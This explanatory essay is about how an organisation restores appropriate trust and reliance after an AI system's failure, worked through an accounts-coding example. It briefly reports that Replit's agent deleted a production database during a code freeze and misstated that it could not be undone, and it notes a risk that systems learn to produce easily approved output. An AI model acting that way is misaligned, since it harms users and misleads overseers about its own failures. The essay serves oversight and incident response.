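A promise to do better gives people who believe it a reason to discount the last failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a robot's promise raised trust more than an explanation did. In another experiment they cite, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than a robot that had said nothing about its first failure. A promise gives people a specific expectation, so the next failure is a broken commitment as well as an error.

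The effect of a repair attempt also depends on the listener. In Esterwood and Robert's experiment with 100 people (abstract on CPS-VO), a person's attitude affected how well promises worked more than it affected other forms of repair.

A general promise that errors won't recur is almost certain to be broken if the system makes many decisions. Suppose the accounts department tells its reviewers that the system won't make such mistakes again. If the system remains 95% reliable, a reviewer who handles 50 invoices a day and catches 60% of errors has a 78% chance of catching another error the next day. The department can keep a more specific promise, such as not coding credit notes automatically until the vendor has fixed and retested the system.

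### Denials and repeated failures

If people believe a system's denial that a failure was its fault, they have no reason to lower their estimate of its reliability. This may be why denial did best at preserving high trust in the delivery experiment. It did not help when participants' trust was already low, perhaps because they no longer believed the robot.

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports a larger experiment, with 240 participants according to Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’*. Each participant worked with a robot that made several mistakes and responded with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. After repeated failures, no message fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy, and denials did worst. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects. They restored the belief that the robot meant well, but not the belief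 that it was able or had integrity.

The experiment does not establish a general limit on repairing trust, although Robert says in the University of Michigan's *Robot*, a news item about the experiment, that trust "cannot be fully restored" after three violations and repairs. The robot kept failing, so participants had good reason to doubt its ability. Webb and colleagues point out that trust also may not have had time to recover between mistakes. It might have recovered if the robot had then worked perfectly for a month. Esterwood gives more useful advice in the same article, saying that a robot should master a task before anyone tries to repair trust in it.

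Some denials of fault are true. If a supplier prints the wrong project number on an invoice and the system follows it, the department should tell reviewers that the mistake was the supplier's, because the error is little evidence of how well the system works. Mangalindan and colleagues accept such denials but advise against using denial to shift blame when the robot was at fault. A false denial also hides information that reviewers need to catch the next error.

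### When reassurance makes decisions worse

The main objection to all four messages is that they can raise trust without making the AI more reliable. If trust was already too high, or was low for good reason, raising it worsens calibration.

The delivery experiment illustrates the problem. A successful solo delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. At a success rate of 75%, sending the robot alone was worth

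0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

on average, less than half the reward for steering. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time for the two to be equal. On points alone, participants with low trust were right to keep control, and a message that won them back cost them points. The long explanations even told people that staff had dealt with the cause or were fixing it, while the robots' success rate stayed at 75%.

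An apology after an error can help or harm an accounts team, depending on how reliable the system is. Suppose the team reviews 10,000 outputs a month. After a bad error, reviewers become suspicious of everything, catching 80% of the system's errors but also overriding 5% of its correct outputs. An apology calms them, and they return to catching 60% of errors and overriding 1% of correct outputs. If the system is 95% reliable, they make 380 fewer needless overrides a month and miss 100 more errors. If it is only 80% reliable, they make 320 fewer needless overrides and miss 400 more errors. If one missed error does as much harm as ten needless overrides, the apology does more harm than good whenever reliability is below about 98%.

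In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 doctors an AI's diagnoses of lung conditions, with its reasoning laid out in four formats. Highlighted text earned the highest trust ratings, but the format had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. However, the experiment couldn't have shown much improvement, because the doctors averaged at least 95% accuracy even when the AI was less reliable.

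Defenders of explanations reply that a specific account of when the system fails can help people tell its good outputs from its bad ones. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this. Participants labelled 30 items with an AI's help, and some also read descriptions of how the AI behaved on particular kinds of item. The descriptions improved accuracy in the tasks with reviews and pictures of birds, but not in the one with satellite images. In the first two tasks, participants with the descriptions also became more accurate as they went on. Their stated opinions of the AI did not differ significantly from those of people who had its help without the descriptions.

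This is the reverse of what happened with the doctors, whose trust ratings changed while their accuracy didn't. It only partly supports the reply, because participants read the descriptions as part of the task, not as a response to a failure that had shaken their trust. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a specific explanation can undo an overreaction.

Accurate information about a flaw can also lower trust. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people trusted an AI less when they learned that its stated confidence didn't match its accuracy. That is the right response to an overconfident AI, but they also trusted the predictions of an underconfident AI less (4.42 against 4.99), although its predictions were better than its confidence suggested. People who are told about a flaw also need to know whether it means they should trust the AI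 more or less.

In the credit-note case, an explanation can help reviewers miss fewer errors. At a catch rate of 60%, they would miss 80 of the 200 wrong credit notes and 120 of the other 300 errors. If the department tells them that the system ignores minus signs, they can code every credit note themselves. They would then miss only the 120 other errors and make no extra needless overrides. The explanation is useful even to a reviewer whose general trust in the system hasn't changed.

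An explanation's value depends on whether it identifies the real cause of the error. In the chatbot experiment, the researchers wrote the explanations, and Ashktorab and colleagues note that a chatbot would have to detect its own mistake, find the cause and adapt its behaviour. A plausible but wrong explanation could send reviewers to check the wrong invoices. Before the department passes on the explanation about minus signs, someone should run a few dozen past credit notes and some ordinary invoices through the system to see which ones it gets wrong.

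## The steps from a visible failure back to normal use

The department now knows that its system ignores minus signs. That helps reviewers with the next credit note, but the team still has to correct the ones already in the ledger and work out when the system can safely handle credit notes again. The order of the steps matters because one step can destroy what another depends on. If the vendor installs a fix on the first day, for example, nobody may be able to rerun the faulty version to see what else it got wrong.

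| Step | Purpose | Output | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit use | Stop new errors | A list of tasks the system may still do | Switching off everything, or nothing |
| 2. Preserve records | Keep the evidence | Saved documents, proposals, decisions and version numbers | Letting the vendor update the system first |
| 3. Look back | Find errors that reviewers already accepted | A list of affected outputs, each corrected or cleared | Correcting only the ones that drew complaints |
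| 4. Decide what failed | Choose the right remedy | A written cause, tested on examples | Blaming whoever clicked "accept" |
| 5. Fix and retest | Show that the failed type of task now works | A test result on cases the vendor hasn't seen | Retesting only the example that failed |
| 6. Tell users | Let people rely on the system where it is sound | A notice of what failed, where, and what still works | Announcing the end of the problem too early |
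| 7. Return in stages | Limit the harm if the fix is incomplete | A schedule with conditions for moving on and stepping back | Returning to normal all at once, or never |

Reviewers need a one-line warning on the first day. The sixth step, a fuller account, has to wait until the team knows what happened.

### Professional practice and experiment

Most of this sequence rests on professional practice. The closest published guidance is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which the US standards agency wrote for attacks on computer systems. Under that guidance, an organisation contains the incident, preserves the records, looks for the root cause and estimates the extent of the damage. It then verifies restored systems before putting them back online, and declares the recovery over only when they meet set criteria. NIST's *Manage*, part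 of a playbook on AI risk that the agency is revising, has similar advice for AI systems, including criteria for redeploying a component after a failure.

Neither document specifies how many correct outputs would justify a return to normal use. Both also focus on the system rather than on how people rely on it. NIST recommends monitoring the performance of restored systems, but a system can perform perfectly while its reviewers reject half of its output, so a team has to add its own check of reliance. More specific guidance may be some way off. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) listed recommendations for AI malfunctions as work the agency planned to start and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient.

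Only one of the seven steps, telling users, has direct experimental evidence, and the results are mixed, as the previous section described. The test sizes below follow from probability theory. None of the experiments described so far compared teams that followed such a sequence with teams that didn't, so the case for limiting use, looking back and returning in stages rests on other professions having found these steps useful.

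### Limiting use

Credit notes make up 200 of the department's 10,000 monthly documents. Coding them by hand at three minutes each takes ten hours a month. If the department switched the whole system off, coding everything by hand would take 500 hours a month, 490 of them spent on documents that the fault doesn't affect and that the system codes correctly about 97% of the time.

The team can set a narrow limit only if it can tell which outputs are affected. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that organisations which can't see how an AI system reached its outputs may suspend far more of it than they need to. If the department had seen only one strange payment and didn't know the cause, it would be reasonable to stop all automatic coding for a day or two. It could then resume automatic coding for each type of invoice once a sample of that type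 had been checked and found correct.

The software should enforce the limit, since an AI can fail to follow an instruction. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held the live data. It told him that he couldn't undo the deletion. He recovered the data by hand anyway (Fortune, 2025), which is a reason not to rely on a system's own account of how bad its failure is.

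Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within days in a statement that NDTV reproduced. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. This addressed a weakness in the workflow, because Replit had previously used one database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*. Masad also announced a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change their code, and promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem.

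According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. This is a much stronger limit than a freeze that depends on the agent following instructions. However, when a user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, including any deleted tables, carry over to the production database after the user reviews them. Lemkin wrote on SaaStr that the company had addressed most of the faults he had met, but he questioned whether such tools were ready for commercial apps.

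Replit limited what the agent could do, identified a cause, changed the product and told its users. The press reports don't mention any search for similar deletions in other customers' apps, or any measurement of whether users changed how closely they supervised the agent afterwards.

### Preserving logs and versions

Before anyone changes the system, the department should save the original credit notes, the system's proposals, the reviewers' decisions, and the version and settings in use on each date. It should also ask the vendor to keep the faulty version available. Some records are deleted automatically. The platform in the chest X-ray trial, for example, deleted monitoring data after 30 days.

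The team also has to decide who may open the records. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that intermittently degraded the company's Claude models in August and early September 2025. Its privacy controls protect users, but they slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults had appeared. An accounts department can investigate problems with its own invoices more easily, provided that somebody has permission to share examples with the vendor.

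### Looking back through accepted outputs

HSE's *Guideline for Conducting a Look-back Review* (2022), from Ireland's health service, sets out a formal procedure for hospitals to use when a number of people may have been exposed to a specific hazard. The review is meant to identify who was harmed and how to care for them. Faulty equipment or a concern about missed diagnoses in radiology can trigger one. Staff first make a preliminary assessment, then a risk assessment to decide whether to continue. If they do, they audit the cases against explicit standards and recall the patients who need attention.

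Suppose the department's saved versions show that the minus-sign fault began with an update three months ago. Since then, the system has got the sign wrong on all 600 credit notes it processed. Reviewers caught their usual 60%, overriding 360 and accepting 240.

The department should recheck all 240 entries, which takes 12 hours, because each wrong entry needs its own correction. A $500 credit recorded as a $500 charge leaves the account $1,000 out. Checking a sample of 60 would confirm the fault but leave the other 180 entries uncorrected.

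Wrong signs are probably rarer among the 360 overridden credit notes, but a reviewer may have changed the account without correcting the sign. Checking a random 60 would be enough to start with. If none of them has the wrong sign, the team can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 5% of the 360 (18 notes) do.

Sampling is most useful for records the fault may not have affected at all. Ordinary invoices with a discount line also contain a minus sign, and reviewers might have accepted 3,000 of these in the three months. Rechecking them all would take 150 hours, while a random 300 would take 15. If all 300 are right, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 30 of the 3,000, or 1%, are wrong. Rechecking the other 2,700 would take 135 more hours and probably find fewer than 27 errors, or one every five hours at best. The department might reasonably stop there, after checking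 the largest invoices individually. But if any of the 300 has the wrong sign, the fault extends beyond credit notes, and the team should either recheck the whole group or find out what distinguishes that invoice from the rest.

The start date needs a check too. Checking 20 credit notes from before the update would expose a fault that affected half or more of them. But if the older version got one in ten wrong, all 20 would still be right about 12% of the time.

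A hurried look-back can do harm. NIST warns that a superficial search may underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere. The consulting firm Deloitte Australia seems to have had this problem in 2025, after it delivered a government report on the automated rules that penalise jobseekers. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025). An academic noticed the errors, and a journalist asked Deloitte about four of the sources on 22 August.

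In a letter included in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), Deloitte explained that staff had used AI tools at the end of the project to complete the citations and shorten a summary of a court case. The firm checked the rest of the report and a companion statement, and found further errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* shows that the journalist sent a second list during this review, this time of faulty case citations.

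A corrected report, dated 26 September, followed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), which carries the report, described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". On 3 February 2026 the department replaced that version to make further corrections, so the first corrected version was not yet right. The department did not attribute the further corrections to AI in its notice.

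The look-back Deloitte described covered the documents from one project, but the way of working that caused the failure could have affected other projects. In November 2025 a Canadian province asked Deloitte to review a $1.6 million report with inaccurate citations, also suspected to come from AI, according to Semafor's *Deloitte faces new scrutiny over suspected AI-generated mistakes* (2025). Deloitte's national firms are legally separate, which makes it harder to search across them. An accounts department with two offices using the same system doesn't have that obstacle and should search both.

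### Deciding what failed

The Irish guideline stresses that a look-back identifies the damage but not how it came about, and requires a separate incident review to find the cause.

The patterns in the earlier table of alarms can suggest whether to suspect the system, the reviewers or the mix of work. In a visible failure, more than one may be at fault. Here the system misread the credit notes, and reviewers accepted 240 of them. If reviewers catch about 60% of wrong signs, as they do of other errors, credit notes gave them no special trouble. If they catch only 20%, the team should check the screen before the reviewers, because it may show totals without their signs. The Irish health service holds that individual staff shouldn't answer for failings of a system they can't control.

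Deloitte gave two accounts of its own failure. In its September letter, it said staff had reviewed the AI's output in accordance with their training and the firm's policies, correcting some errors but missing others. In an October apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts call for different remedies. If staff followed the process and still missed invented papers, the process needs a stronger check, such as opening every cited source. If they didn't follow it, they might skip a stronger check too. The firm also refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reports, but the refund doesn't show which account is right.

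### Fixing and retesting on the failed type

The vendor will need examples, and the department has 600. The department should hand over 300, chosen at random, and keep the rest to test the fix, because a fix can work on the examples its makers used and fail on others.

How many correct outputs are enough? Suppose the system's true reliability on credit notes is R. The chance that n random cases are all correct is Rⁿ. To support a reliability of at least R with confidence C, the team needs a clean run that would be unlikely if the system were any worse:

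Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% reliability at 95% confidence, n is ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4, which rounds up to 59. For 99% reliability at the same confidence, n is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Quality Digest calls this formula the success run theorem and says it is one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in pass-or-fail testing. The rule of three approximates the formula and gives 60 and 300. The 300 credit notes that the department held back are therefore just enough to support 99% reliability at 95% confidence.

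The result holds only if the cases are a random draw from the work the system will do, so 59 credit notes from one supplier won't do. The system must also stay the same during and after the test, because an update invalidates the result. Finally, the person checking the outputs must judge them correctly, since a poor system will appear error-free if the checker overlooks its mistakes.

The team also has to set the number of cases in advance. A department that keeps watching until it sees 59 correct outputs in a row will eventually see them. A system that is right exactly 95% of the time produces such a run after about 390 outputs on average, and a less accurate system will also produce one, but takes longer on average. If the team wants to allow one error, it should decide that beforehand and test 93 cases for 95% reliability or 473 for 99%.

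It must also define an error. After the fix, the system will presumably still put some credit notes in the wrong account, as it does with about 3% of other documents. If those counted as errors, the system would pass a 59-case test only 17% of the time and almost never pass a 299-case test, even if the minus-sign fault were completely fixed. The test should therefore count only wrong signs, which a proper repair ought to bring close to zero, while the ordinary spot checks cover wrong accounts. Even then, a system that still got one sign in 1,000 wrong would fail the 299-case test about a quarter of the time, so the failed case should be examined before concluding that the whole repair was useless.

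#### Tests that missed the fault

Anthropic's faults in 2025 show that both repairs and tests can mislead. In December 2024, its engineers installed a workaround for a bug that occasionally made Claude drop the most probable next piece of text. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had hidden. Another fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The company's standard evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic committed to developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems customers use.

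Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case, in which three changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026 each made the company's coding tool worse for some users. One reduced how much reasoning the model did by default. Another contained a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The third was an instruction to keep answers short. The company had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. Its evaluations had again failed to reproduce the problem at first. Its engineers had tested the instruction for weeks without seeing any decline, and they found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they ran a broader set.

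Part of the trouble was that Anthropic's staff didn't always use the same setup as customers. Even when they tested the public version, an unrelated display change suppressed the bug that discarded reasoning in most of their sessions. The company now plans to have more staff use the exact public version. The accounts department can do the same by running its 300 credit notes through the live system with its ordinary settings, because a demonstration copy at the vendor's office may behave differently.

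In both episodes, Anthropic found the causes, withdrew or repaired the faulty changes, and explained them in unusual detail. Neither post-mortem describes a look-back through work the degraded models had produced. In April the company reset every subscriber's usage limits, which gave people more use of the tool but didn't help them find bad code they had already accepted. A user could have used the published dates to do a partial look-back, rechecking code from long sessions between 26 March and 10 April.

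### Telling users what is still sound

A useful notice lets reviewers change how they handle one type of document without changing how they handle the rest. The department might write that the system recorded credit notes as charges from April to June, that staff will code them by hand until further notice, and that a check of 300 invoices with discounts found no such error. It should add that the system still picks the wrong account about as often as before, so that nobody takes the result on discounts as a reason to stop checking.

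Timing an announcement is difficult because people want an answer before the investigation is over. In late August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had rolled back the cause of a 56.5-hour decline in one model's quality, in a notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The notice was accurate about that fault, but a separate routing error hadn't yet reached its worst hour. The company was more careful in September. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), it reported on the 12th that it had dealt with the causes and would keep monitoring, and it declared the incident resolved only on the 17th.

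Users may stay doubtful after a full explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that several of Claude Code's heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions, and quoted one who appreciated the April post-mortem but still didn't trust the fix. That distrust seems reasonable, since the company's tests had twice missed faults that customers noticed.

A claim that everything else is sound also needs its own evidence. In the corrected version of its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion to the main report, Deloitte said that the corrections "in no way impact or affect" its findings and recommendations. That is plausible, since staff used AI on the citations only after the review was finished. But the project also used a separate tool based on ChatGPT to help analyse the welfare system's computer code. Because the firm's checks had missed invented papers, readers would want to know how anyone had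 checked that analysis.

### Returning the task in stages

The test on past credit notes can't guarantee that the system will handle new ones, which may come from new suppliers or in new layouts. A staged return gives the system its task back while someone is still in a position to catch a failure. Credit notes arrive at about ten per working day, so a schedule might look like this:

| Stage | How staff handle credit notes | Second check | Move on when |
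|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trial | They code by hand, without seeing the system's proposals | Compare every proposal with the entry made by hand | The first 59 proposals have the right sign (6 working days) |
| Full review | Reviewers see the proposals again | A second person checks every credit note before posting | The next 240 also have the right sign, making 299 (about 5 weeks) |
| Sampled review | As in ordinary work | A second person checks a random 100 a month | Three months pass without a wrong sign, and reviewers' reliance is sound |
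| Normal use | As in ordinary work | The monthly spot check | |

The first 59 credit notes support only the claim that the system gets at least 95% of signs right, so a second person still checks everything in the next stage. Six days of work may also be unrepresentative if some suppliers send their credit notes at the end of the month. The 299 take six weeks to arrive, so they will include at least one month-end.

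The team should write down the rule for stepping back before the return begins, while nobody is yet impatient to finish. If even one wrong sign appears at any stage, credit notes go back to manual coding and the team reviews those accepted since the last full check. This is strict, but a repaired system should rarely make this error. If it still got one sign in 1,000 wrong, a monthly sample of 100 would trigger the rule about one month in ten.

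The rule for credit notes posted to the wrong account should be looser. At the usual error rate of 3%, about three of the 100 sampled notes will be in the wrong account, and sometimes five or six by chance. Nine or more is outside the ordinary control limit, and the task should then go back to full review. It should also go back to full review after a vendor update, until the team has rerun the 300 past credit notes and seen another 59 new ones processed correctly.

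Teams are most likely to leave out the last condition in the schedule, sound reliance. Once the fault is gone, the system should get about 194 of each month's 200 credit notes right. If reviewers remember the failure and still override 30% of the correct ones, they would undo about 58 a month, so the repair would achieve much less than the test results suggest. In the betting experiment described in the previous section, people remained cautious long after the AI had returned to normal. The hospital-robot experiment, though small, gives some reason to let reviewers see good results accumulate instead of relying on reassuring messages.

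The opposite problem can develop during full review, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague will check every credit note has less reason to check it carefully. The department can test for this by planting about 30 credit notes with wrong signs over the three months of sampled review. With 30, it can estimate the group's catch rate only to within about 18 percentage points, but that is enough to detect a fall from 60% to 20%.

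Organisations do use staged returns for systems that have caused harm. People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026* reports that Australia's government planned to gradually restore the welfare rules Deloitte had reviewed, starting on 26 October 2026. The government had paused key parts of the rules after findings that some payment cancellations were unlawful. Those rules are automated but aren't AI. Anthropic's closest equivalent is a commitment to release some future changes gradually, after a trial period. That could catch a new fault early, but it wouldn't show whether existing users had gone back to checking the tool's work about as closely as it deserves. None of the accounts from Replit, Deloitte or Anthropic includes such a measurement. Cancelled subscriptions show that some people left, but not how those who stayed now decide what to accept.

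## Changing the review so that reliance stays matched to reliability

Once credit notes are back in normal use, the same ten reviewers will face the same screen and the same load of 50 invoices a day. If their catch rate fell from 60% to 30% under those conditions once, it could fall again, however well the vendor has repaired the system. The department may therefore need to change the review itself.

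### Confidence scores

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each output, which reviewers can use to decide where to look harder. This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that outputs with a score of 84% are right about 84% of the time. Suppose the accounts system gives each of its 10,000 invoices one of three scores:

| Confidence score | Invoices | Errors if the scores are calibrated | Errors after a bad update |
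|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,000 | 80 | 400 |
| 84% | 1,500 | 240 | 75 |
| 64% | 500 | 180 | 25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |

With calibrated scores, 420 of the 500 errors are among the 2,000 invoices with the two lower scores. A reviewer who slows down for those invoices, a fifth of the total, checks 84% of the errors slowly. After the bad update, the system is still right 95% of the time overall, but its scores are no longer related to which invoices it gets wrong. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and accuracy weighted by the number of invoices, is now 6.4 percentage points. A reviewer who still slows down for low scores now checks 100 of the errors slowly and the other 400 quickly.

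Calibrated confidence scores aren't enough by themselves. A system that was right on 95% of invoices and showed 95% confidence beside every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help a reviewer choose which invoices to check.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how the quality of an AI's confidence labels affects people's decisions. They gave 184 people 20 fairly hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a scripted AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence was calibrated on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), miscalibrated on seven (low when right, high when wrong) and medium on five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated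 puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

Participants seem to have trusted the confidence labels. They rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that they partly sensed the mismatch. But the label affected ratings much more, with high-confidence advice rated 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. A team therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to complain when the confidence scores become miscalibrated.

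Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so part of the gap may be due to which puzzles happened to get which labels. The miscalibrated scores were about as misleading as scores can be. People who saw them mostly lost the benefit of the AI's help rather than doing worse than they would have alone, but people in a pilot had solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so there was little room to do worse.

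The department should check the scores after every model update, because vendors may not have done so. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports for major models released since GPT-4 and found none that measured whether confidence matched correctness. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models self-consistent, these models are often overconfident, and reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards good answers, can worsen their calibration.

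The department can also run this check on the fixed set of 500 past invoices that it reruns after updates. If the scores are calibrated, the 400 or so invoices that score 99% should contain about four errors, but after the bad update they would contain about 20.

A change in the incoming work can also make the scores less reliable. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), putting text into capital letters cut a model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted to ordinary text reduced the error to 0.169, while one fitted to capitalized text reduced it to 0.116. A department that takes on a large supplier with an unusual invoice layout might also need a new correction.

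*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work in which such a correction needed only 50 labelled examples to recover most of the lost calibration. The department would need more than 50 invoices, because a random sample of that size would contain only two or three errors. The method rescales the scores without changing their order, so it couldn't fix the scores after the bad update in the table, where high-scoring invoices are no more likely to be right than low-scoring ones. The department should hide those scores until the vendor has fixed them.

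### Traffic lights and standing warnings

A nudge steers people's choices without restricting them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of a nudge with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors in three of these recommendations. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numeric rating with a red, orange or green light.

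The light was based on three AI models' ratings of their own confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light would be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

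This is encouraging, because the 20-hour course in the team's earlier trial had left physicians open to the same kind of error. But the score combines the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, and it doesn't separate rejecting wrong advice from accepting right advice. Physicians also got both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the accuracy figure had any effect.

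The light nudges physicians and also gives them a second opinion on each case. Its value depends on whether the three models spot ChatGPT's errors. They may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones, particularly because one of the three was GPT-5.1 itself and models from different companies sometimes fail on the same questions. Before buying such a light, an accounts team could test it on old invoices with known errors and count how many turn red.

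A warning that never changes probably does less. A reviewer who sees "AI can make mistakes" above all 50 of the day's invoices can't tell from it which two or three are wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people got a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

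### Help that depends on the reviewer's trust

Explanations and delays take time, so it would be useful to save them for moments when a person is likely to rely on the system badly. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with a simulated AI. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

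Doctors' trust in the AI on one problem predicted their behaviour on the next. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they then accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the adaptive version, people whose trust was below 5 saw a short explanation supporting the AI's answer, and people whose trust was above 8 saw reasons why it might be wrong. The supporting explanations reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. The counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23%. Giving supporting explanations at every disagreement worked less well and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people saw too many misleading explanations and stopped believing them.

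On the science questions, they also tested a ten-second wait between seeing the AI's answer and making a final decision. The wait reduced over-reliance when trust was high, a better result than cognitive forcing achieved in the heart-sound study. But each version of the experiment had only 20 or 30 people, and the main results pool their decisions, so a few people with extreme trust may have had a large influence on those results.

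A drawback of the supporting explanations in real work is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a persuasive case for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A distrustful clerk would get an equally fluent argument for classifying the invoice as "office supplies" whether it was for pens or a forklift.

The scheme also depends on knowing how much each person trusts the system. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which a clerk with 50 invoices a day won't do for long. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of estimating trust from past interactions instead. The estimates correlated with people's own ratings at between 0.25 and 0.51. None of the methods had an F1 score above 0.5 for picking out moments of high or low trust. F1 combines the share of real cases a method finds with the share of its alarms that are right, so a method that missed half of those moments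 and was wrong in half of its alarms would score 0.5. The methods also used information about whether the AI's recent answers were right, which an accounts team rarely has on the day.

Even a good estimate might miss the drift a team most wants to correct. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system that tracked the AI's performance and people's trust during use, participants did not revise their trust on 16 of the 25 occasions when the AI got worse. High trust is reasonable when the AI is 95% reliable.

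The catch rate is measurable enough for this purpose, but trust doesn't seem to be yet. When the planted-error chart signals a drop in that rate, the department could turn on a ten-second wait for everyone. The wait would add nearly 28 hours a month if it applied to all 10,000 invoices, but less than six if it applied only to the 2,000 with lower scores.

### Fewer approvals, with more time for each

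Reviewers who give every invoice 40 seconds spend 111 hours a month, most of it on outputs that are right. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue for treating expert attention as a scarce resource. They write about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often ask users to approve each step. Their recommendations include setting limits within which an agent can act without approval, and requiring explicit confirmation before a consequential step. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts, which is consistent with this advice.

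In the accounts department, software can do the checks that need no judgement, such as whether the lines add up to the total or whether the same invoice number has appeared before. A person should still confirm large payments whatever their score, because recovering money sent to a supplier is harder than correcting a wrong budget code.

The department could go further and post the 8,000 invoices with a score of 99% without any review. If reviewers caught 60% of errors and overrode 1% of correct outputs in that group, they would catch 48 errors a month but wrongly change 79 correct assignments. Unless a missed error is clearly worse than a needless override, reviewing those invoices does more harm than good.

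The time saved would allow over three minutes for each of the other 2,000 invoices, long enough to code them from scratch. The change would reduce missed errors only if reviewers caught more than about 71% of the errors in those invoices. The unreviewed invoices contain 80 errors. If the catch rate on the rest stayed at 60%, reviewers would miss another 168, for a total of 248 compared with 200 before. At 80%, the total would be 164. The prevalence effect would probably raise the catch rate, since a fifth of the invoices that reviewers see would now be wrong, but needless overrides would probably rise too.

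The plan also relies completely on the confidence scores. After the bad update, 400 errors a month would go straight into the ledger, so the department needs to keep spot-checking the unreviewed group. A random sample of 300 would contain about three errors in a normal month and about 15 after that update.

#### Keeping reviewers able to judge

A reviewer who sees only doubtful invoices may forget what ordinary ones look like, and that knowledge is often what makes an odd one stand out. Mitchell and colleagues extend this worry to oversight in general, starting from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. They add that if a vendor uses approvals as evidence of success in training, tired reviewers could teach the system to produce output that is easy to approve. The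 department can reduce that risk by sending the vendor answers that a second person has checked, instead of unchecked approvals.

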